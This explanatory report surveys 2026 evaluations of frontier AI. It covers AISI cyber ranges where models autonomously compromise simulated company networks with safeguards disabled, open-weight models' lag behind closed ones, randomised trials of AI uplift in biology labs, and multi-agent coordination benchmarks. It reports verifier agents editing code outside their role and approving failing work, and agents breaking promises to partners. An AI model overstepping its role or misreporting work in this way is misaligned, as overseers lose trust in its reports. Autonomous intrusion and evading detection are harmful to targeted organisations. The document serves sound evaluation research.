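AISI arranged the weaknesses in The Last Ones to lead to the goal, so it knew before any model tried that the goal could be reached. A model that finishes has found and followed a route that AISI designed to work. The planted weaknesses also resemble those in training exercises for security students, which may have helped the model.

The specialists who designed the Zero Energy range tried to leave no attack path through its network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they considered likely threats and had the security design reviewed, and the range tests whether a model can still find and exploit a path. The models found one, so they had noticed something that people with full knowledge of the design had missed or underestimated. A real company is in much the same position, since it doesn't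 leave routes open on purpose and usually doesn't know which ones it has overlooked.

Failure is less informative, however, when a network has no planted route. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they were too weak or whether the network had no way through. ExploitGym has the same problem with flaws that may be impossible to exploit. GPT-6 Astra's success showed that a route existed, so Sol's failures meant that it had missed something another model could find. A range with no planted route also has no ready-made list of steps, so evaluators find it harder to give credit for partial progress.

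Twelve successes in twelve runs support a success rate above about 78 per cent, but only on this network. The two Astra models' 23 successful runs were all against this same network, and if they all relied on the same gap, closing it might stop them all. AISI would need several networks, built independently to the same standard, to estimate how often such a model could get through defences of this quality.

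### An error in the router, and other caveats

AISI misconfigured the router when it set up the Zero Energy range, so the models could reach the company's protected internal services from the start. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The models still had no account on the company's systems.

A company testing its own network would count finding such an error as a success, because it could correct the router and be safer. For AISI, the error made the measurement less useful, because the runs did not show whether the models could have got in from outside. They did show what the models could do after that stage, which is also where AISI's earlier ranges began. The comparison between models is probably still valid. The error was in the range, so Sol presumably had the same advantage, and it still failed every time.

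The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. Zero Energy ran automatic security software on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for alarms or tried to remove the intruder. A median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra nearly two days, which would have given an alert security team a lot of time to react. Nobody knows how many of the 23 runs would have succeeded against such a team. Irregular's results give some reason for doubt, because GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time, and this was the only skill in which it had hardly improved on Sol. However, many companies have nobody watching at night, and at $168, an attacker could afford to try more than one company.

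AISI had also switched off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company that had these features on and installed updates promptly would have been a harder target, but it is uncertain how much harder, since the models might have found another route.

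The simulated company, Zero Energy, was also unusual because it was small, kept all its systems on its own premises, and had no employees using them. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security tools, which the test did not cover. These services may make a real network harder to attack. A real network may also be easier to attack, because real networks accumulate old machines and forgotten accounts, which Zero Energy did not have.

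AISI tested all three models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public who gave the released product the same goal might get a refusal. The models also worked alone. AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, and it says that human guidance, a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results.

Some of these caveats suggest that the result overstates the models' abilities, and others that it understates them. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports AISI's view that the published results are a lower bound on the models' abilities. This is reasonable for the tasks the models faced, but the results don't show that the models could have avoided detection, because the test gave them no reason to hide.

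AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Part of OpenAI's definition of that threshold concerns whole attacks on well-protected targets. Zero Energy is closer to this than a test of one browser, because the models received only a goal and did the rest themselves. It is debatable whether a network that nobody is monitoring counts as well protected.

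The NCSC was concerned about ordinary companies. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told organisations that the newest models could possibly, even probably, break into some British companies' networks, given the level of security the NCSC usually sees. Zero Energy is better evidence for this than for claims about the best-defended targets, because a model that can get through a network designed by specialists will probably find a way through some networks designed with less care. The NCSC advised organisations to redo any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

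### How far open-weight models trail

OpenAI can put safeguards on the public version of Astra and monitor its users. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't withdraw it. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to reach the level of the best closed ones. This delay gives defenders some time to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without restrictions.

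In July 2026, AISI estimated this interval at four to seven months. The lower figure is GLM-5.2's lag on the short tasks. The higher one comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled.

AISI could not tell from these runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular security skill or struggled to sustain a long task. The distinction matters for forecasts because developers are working hard to improve models at long tasks in general, so a model held back only by this might catch up quickly. AISI also considered the ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks because it had few ranges. It made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them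 slightly.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, fell further behind. It did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks. But a run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. An attacker could buy about seventy runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs are of little use if the model always gets stuck at the same point, but could matter a great deal if it occasionally gets past it.

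In the July estimate, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the large advances of April 2026. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those advances. Early evidence was mixed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 that month. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best models on The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, it did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

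Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 was released in June, four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro and five months before Kimi's weights were published. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, but AISI treated it as representative of the best closed models of June. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed about the same, while the abilities available to everyone had increased.

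One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, says every machine has real-time antivirus software and the company has disabled weaker ways of logging in. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the end in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, either model could be considerably better than the other. However, AISI found the models comparable on all three ranges, which is stronger evidence than the result on one range.

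Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If the failed runs cost about as much, an attacker with a 30 per cent success rate would spend roughly $140 per success. That is still far less than an expert's time would cost, although Doing Life, like AISI's other ranges, is a small network.

Both models ran in the same scaffold with the same kind of tools. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and Kimi refused nothing. This is a fair comparison of ability, but it understates the difference for an attacker, who would have to get past Anthropic's safeguards to use Mythos 5 this way but could download Kimi.

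Neither model completed Zero Energy. Public evidence as of early December 2026 shows that anyone can download a model able to take over a small network with basic protections in some attempts, but only closed models have got through a network hardened by specialists. The NCSC does not expect this difference to last long. Assuming a lag of four to six months, it thinks open-weight models will probably have abilities similar to those of the Astra models by 2027.

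## Trials with people in biology

In a biology laboratory, a person normally has to choose the materials, handle them and notice when something has gone wrong, whereas a model that breaks into a simulated network does all the work itself. To measure uplift in biology, evaluators therefore have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't.

People who choose to use AI models may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, so comparing the two would be misleading. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets access to the model. If the groups are large enough, they should be much alike in everything except that access. The comparison group can usually still use the internet, because the trial is meant to measure marginal risk.

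### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves five laboratory tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly chose 77 participants who were allowed to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

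The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. The other two tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

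Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The researchers registered it in advance so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

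### What nine successes can rule out

With so few successes, luck matters a great deal. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead, with 7.8 per cent. The trial's P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, the model group would still get at least four of the nine successes about 76 per cent of the time.

Hong and colleagues estimate that the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The interval for the difference between the two rates is more informative, running from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The trial is good evidence that models did not help an extra one in ten novices complete the core tasks, but they could still have doubled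 a very small chance of success.

The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned for. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Pilot work had suggested that about 19 per cent of people would finish without models and 40 per cent with them. With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90 per cent power to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder for novices than the pilots had suggested. At the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. It had 73 per cent power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

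### Progress on single tasks

More people completed the individual tasks, so these results are less dominated by luck. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates, from which the numbers of people follow:

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
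| Joining DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |

The largest difference was in keeping cells alive. It narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant: 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, against 62 per cent of those without. This second comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to keep attending, so the groups were no longer fully random. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a false positive more likely.

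Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models than without completed 21 of them, all but the final step in joining DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate confirmations, since somebody who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get further, even when they did not finish.

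After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access to AI therefore more likely than not helped, but probably only modestly.

### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the core tasks:

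| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners, but only 17 of them took part.

Forecasters expected models to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points, which is well outside the trial's confidence interval. They also expected the rate to slightly more than double, which the trial could not rule out. Much of their error came from overestimating how many novices would finish without a model.

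The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, they raised it to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success thus roughly doubled their original estimate, presumably because an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill.

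### A trial at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They randomly assigned the 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds to work with or without models. The other ten, from fields such as philosophy and English, alternated between the two conditions, so the trial was only partly randomised.

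Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy increased by a smaller factor, because 4.16 is an odds ratio, but Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "4.16× more accurate", and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the description.

Novices without models were right about 5 per cent of the time, so their odds of success were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.219/1.219, or about 18 per cent. This fits the reported rise to over 17 per cent, since the 5 per cent figure is approximate. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often.

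The gap between the two measures widens when success is common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have these effects at different starting points:

| Accuracy without models | Accuracy with models | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 times |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 times |

The same caution applies to the UK AI Security Institute's study of protocol writing, where access to a model multiplied the odds of success by 4.7.

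Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with experts on four sets of questions, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, while the experts scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the results do not show that a novice with a model is better than an expert with one.

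Models did not help on one long virology design task, where people without them scored 58 per cent and people with them scored 53. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the main scientific paper they needed, and think this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is less certain than the others.

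The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the models too little. An evaluator who tests only the model can therefore overestimate what a novice achieves with it, even on tasks that need no laboratory work.

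### Two smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

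If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. Scientists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done without that help. The study was more useful for seeing how people worked with models. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

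Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few people can complete without AI, because if nearly everybody in the comparison group succeeds, a model has little room to help. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because the task was so hard that few people in either group succeeded. As one remedy, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous part.

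OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a routine method for joining and copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, trained scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA.

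This project tested the model's ideas but did not measure uplift. OpenAI compared the new method with the standard one, but had no second group of scientists try to improve the standard method without a model. Such a group might have found some of the same changes. The figure of 79 applies only to one method in one set-up, and OpenAI does not expect the more novel of the two main changes to replace the standard approach for most purposes. Still, the project shows that a model can make useful suggestions for physical experiments when competent people carry them out and report the results accurately.

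### Why the written and physical results disagree

Odds ratios allow a more direct comparison of the results. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio was about 1.8 for keeping cells alive and about 0.8 for joining DNA. Both are far below the 4.16 in the computer-based trial and the 4.7 in the UK study. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, about 17 people in the model group would have finished, rather than four. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

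One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people usually gain by watching and doing. A novice may read a correct description of healthy cells and still not recognise them under a microscope. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

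More than half of the novices without models still learned to keep cells alive, which surprised the researchers because the task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They base this on their group's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory work.

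Wrong advice from the models was also a large part of the problem. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The analysis concentrated on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work. A model can help with this choice entirely in writing.

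Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Active Site recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. Hands-on skill therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the record of requests suggested.

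If correct advice had led all 60 people to the right choice, and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. But even a smaller improvement could have put the model group clearly ahead of the internet group, in which 14 people succeeded.

Better use of the models might also have helped. Hong and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. People who used models more did not do noticeably better at keeping cells alive, so more use alone might achieve little. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using models, whereas some participants in the computer-based trial had experience in testing them or writing instructions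 for them.

The laboratory tasks also took longer than written tests and required more things to go right. A good early decision counted towards the main result only if the participant completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, whereas one good answer earns the mark in a written test. Models may have helped participants make progress that would have led to more completions in a longer trial.

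The Active Site novices had a fully equipped laboratory and only had to identify what they needed, so access to materials can't explain why they did so poorly. Even a high success rate in such a trial would not show that a novice could do the same working alone at home, where they would also have to obtain the materials and equipment.

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement with the computer-based trial either, because both trials used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But their age does affect how far the laboratory result applies today. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. This is good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but only another trial could measure it. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues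 still described such trials as future work.

### Novices or trained people?

Some critics of the Active Site trial think trained people are more important to study. An experienced biologist who lacks one skill may need only a little help, can ask better questions, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Some past attackers have also had relevant training. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

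If trained people benefit first, a safety policy triggered only when novices succeed may take effect too late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from neighbouring fields may use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A trial that counts only how many people finish could miss these gains, because experts might have finished without a model.

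One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, whatever their training. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include 0.2. An expert attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk. That is possible if nearly all novices fail, but then a small uplift for novices could change the comparison considerably. The assumption that both groups are equally willing to cause harm is also a guess.

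Novices are also easier to study because they are more alike than experts. One biologist may have three years' experience and another twenty, in a different field. Researchers could partly solve this by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, and comparing that expert's two results. But the tasks would have to be equally difficult, and what the expert learned on the first might help with the second.

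Trials with novices help show how many more people could acquire a dangerous skill, and trials with experts could give an earlier warning. The Active Site result is reassuring only about novices in mid-2025. It does not rule out that the same models could have helped a trained biologist substantially.

### How often to run trials

In a post for METR, one of the trial's researchers argues for more studies of experts, but acknowledges that they would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Studies of potentially dangerous research would also need closer oversight.

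The same post recommends running large trials about twice a year. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the Active Site trial lasted eight weeks and took four people more than a year of work in all. AI companies released four new leading models during those eight weeks. Developers could therefore use quick tests for each release and use the trials to check whether those tests still predict what people can do.

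According to the post, the main obstacle to such trials is finding people who can organise them, rather than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Adding another model to an existing trial costs relatively little.

Running trials after release works only if the developer can still act on the results. If a trial finds a large uplift, a company can add stronger safeguards, provided that it has already developed them and has kept control of the model by not publishing the weights.

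## Tests of several AI agents working together

A developer can run many copies of a model at once and let them exchange messages. Such a team may be able to do things that no single agent can, so evaluators also test teams. They want to know whether a team succeeds because its agents coordinate well or because there are many of them. If only the number of agents matters, anyone with enough money can get the same result by running one agent many times, but if the result depends on coordination, a new model that coordinates better could achieve much more for the same money.

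### What coordination consists of

Agents coordinate by dividing the work, sharing what they find, avoiding duplication and correcting one another's errors. An evaluator can measure each of these from a record of the run, for example by counting how often one agent repeats another's work or fixes another's mistake.

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scored teams of agents on the milestones they reached as well as on the finished task. Its six settings ranged from writing research proposals to bargaining over resources. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), having the agents plan together raised milestone achievement by 3 per cent, but adding more agents could lower performance.

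A model that works well alone may not work well with other agents. *MECoBench* (2026) tested models as agents acting in simulated physical environments. Most models did better with a second agent, especially the weak and middling ones, but the InternVL3.5 models did well alone and got worse when a second agent was added.

### More agents mean more attempts

Suppose one agent solves a task 20 per cent of the time. If five such agents work without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A score of 70 per cent from a team of five is therefore almost no evidence of coordination, even though it is three and a half times the score of one agent.

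The 67 per cent figure assumes that the agents fail independently. Copies of the same model often fail for the same reason, which lowers the chance that at least one of the five succeeds. The figure also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer, as with the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task. If the agents have to choose an answer by majority vote, at least three of the five must be right, which happens only about 6 per cent of the time. A team that scored 70 per cent on such a task would have done far better than separate agents that voted. Evaluators should therefore run separate agents on the same tasks as the team, and choose among their answers without using information the team lacked.

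### What a fair comparison holds equal

Five separate attempts may still be too few for a fair comparison, because agents that talk to each other also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many single attempts use as many tokens as a debate. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before replying, the number is

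*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the agent's reply as a share of the tokens in a single attempt. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the formula gives 10 + 10 = 20, so a fair comparison for this team is a single agent with 20 attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that can differ between a team and a single agent: tokens spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of tools or automatic checkers. No experiment can equalise all six, so evaluators should choose which to match before they see the results. An unequal comparison can still be informative if the winner had no more resources than the loser. In that case, a winning team has gained something from coordination, and a losing team's coordination has brought no benefit over running the single agent.

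Results from Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, show how much the choice of opponent matters. These are averages over 14 pairings of a model with a test:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 67.0% |
| Five agents debating | 71.5% |
| Majority vote of five agents before any debate | 74.7% |

The debate did better than a single attempt but worse than a vote on the answers the five agents had given before it began, so the discussion made the team worse.

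A discussion can lower accuracy because agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one 30 per cent of the time, and an agent with the right answer abandons it 10 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the agents start out right, 66 per cent are right after one round. If 85 per cent start out right, the share falls to 81 per cent. With these switching rates, the share rises if it starts below 75 per cent and falls if it starts above.

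Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single agent's one attempt, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single agent got several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below single agents that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that, on questions that require combining several facts, one agent matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens.

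In many of these tests, every agent sees the same question and evidence, so the agents have no information to give each other. Even when agents know different things, discussion adds information only if they share what they know and understand what the others share. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi in which each agent saw only part of the evidence, the debating team scored lower than random guessing among the four choices would.

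### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks that require many steps and tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had a lead agent, but the other agents could also talk to each other. Teams and single agents used the same total number of reasoning tokens.

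| Task | One agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Separate agents |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The separate agents did worst at this task, with 17 per cent.

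Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams performed about the same as a single agent (−0.3 per cent), but the average includes both an 81 per cent improvement and a 70 per cent decline. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide. One kind of team still gained slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent scored above the threshold, and teams gained almost nothing on the command-line tasks, where a single agent scored below it.

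The budgets were also not perfectly equal. Single agents took about 7 turns on average and hybrid teams about 44. If the extra turns gave teams more computing, their losses in Minecraft are more convincing and their gain in finance is less so. The reasoning budget was small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so agents that spent tokens on messages had little left for the task. Teams might do better with the millions of tokens that evaluators now allow in cyber tests.

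### Two agents on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents could message each other but not see each other's work. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and checked whether both features worked.

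Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs did worse despite having more actions available.

On 46 of the tasks, success fell as the groups grew, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. If each extra agent also added a feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to work. If each feature had an independent 83 per cent chance of working, success would fall from 69 per cent to 57 and then 47. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

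Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not significantly increase their success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. Agents broke promises in another 32 per cent, and failed to communicate properly in the rest.

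Agents can avoid some of these failures if they have to follow rules. *Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) let agents propose working rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code, and used software to enforce the rules that the team adopted. On 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model throughout, a single agent succeeded 26 times and a pair with enforced rules 28 times, while an ordinary pair did worse than the single agent. The rules removed the disadvantage of working in a pair, but the difference of two tasks is too small to show an advantage over working alone. *Relic* also excluded 183 of the original 652 tasks as broken, so the original scores may be too low for both pairs and single agents, which attempted the same tasks.

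In a longer experiment, Du and colleagues had single agents and teams of eight build or repair whole programs. They ran ten projects with three models, three times for each set-up, and counted how many groups of related requirements each finished program met in full.

| Set-up | Requirements met | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Ordinary team | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
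| Team with structured choice of tasks | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| Structured team with enforced rules | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The ordinary team did about twice as well as the single agent but used 13 times as many tokens. The structured team's result is better evidence that coordination helps, because that team met about 70 per cent more requirements than the single agent with only about a quarter more tokens. To show that coordination caused the gain, the researchers would still need to give the single agent those extra tokens, or let it make several attempts and keep the best.

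### Checking one another's work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second agent can catch the first one's mistakes by splitting work among a planner that read the full requirements, an executor that wrote the code and a verifier that approved or rejected the result. Access controls kept each agent to its role. When instructions alone defined the roles, verifiers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often, but the teams' success rate hardly changed. The success rate alone therefore could not show whether the agents had cooperated or one had taken over another's job.

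When the verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic check, they approved it 49 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment with one model, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. The planners' messages contained 79 per cent of the critical details in the requirements, but only 24 per cent appeared in the executors' recorded work. The 24 per cent is a minimum, because an executor can act on a detail without repeating it.

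On the 20 per cent of tasks where a single agent had done worst, teams beat it by 15.7 points. On the 60 per cent where it had done best, they trailed by 7 to 10 points. This fits the 45 per cent rule, but some of the pattern could be luck. A second run by the same agent would probably score higher on tasks where the first run was unlucky and lower where it was lucky, so a team no better than the single agent would show a similar pattern. Over all 155 tasks, teams scored half a point higher, which was not a statistically significant difference.

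*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) analysed seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. According to a summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42 per cent of failures came from how people had set up the system, such as defining roles vaguely, and 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes. Most of the rest involved poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs and found that many went wrong after the agents first saw one another's answers. Sometimes the other agents persuaded one to abandon the right answer.

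### What AI developers report

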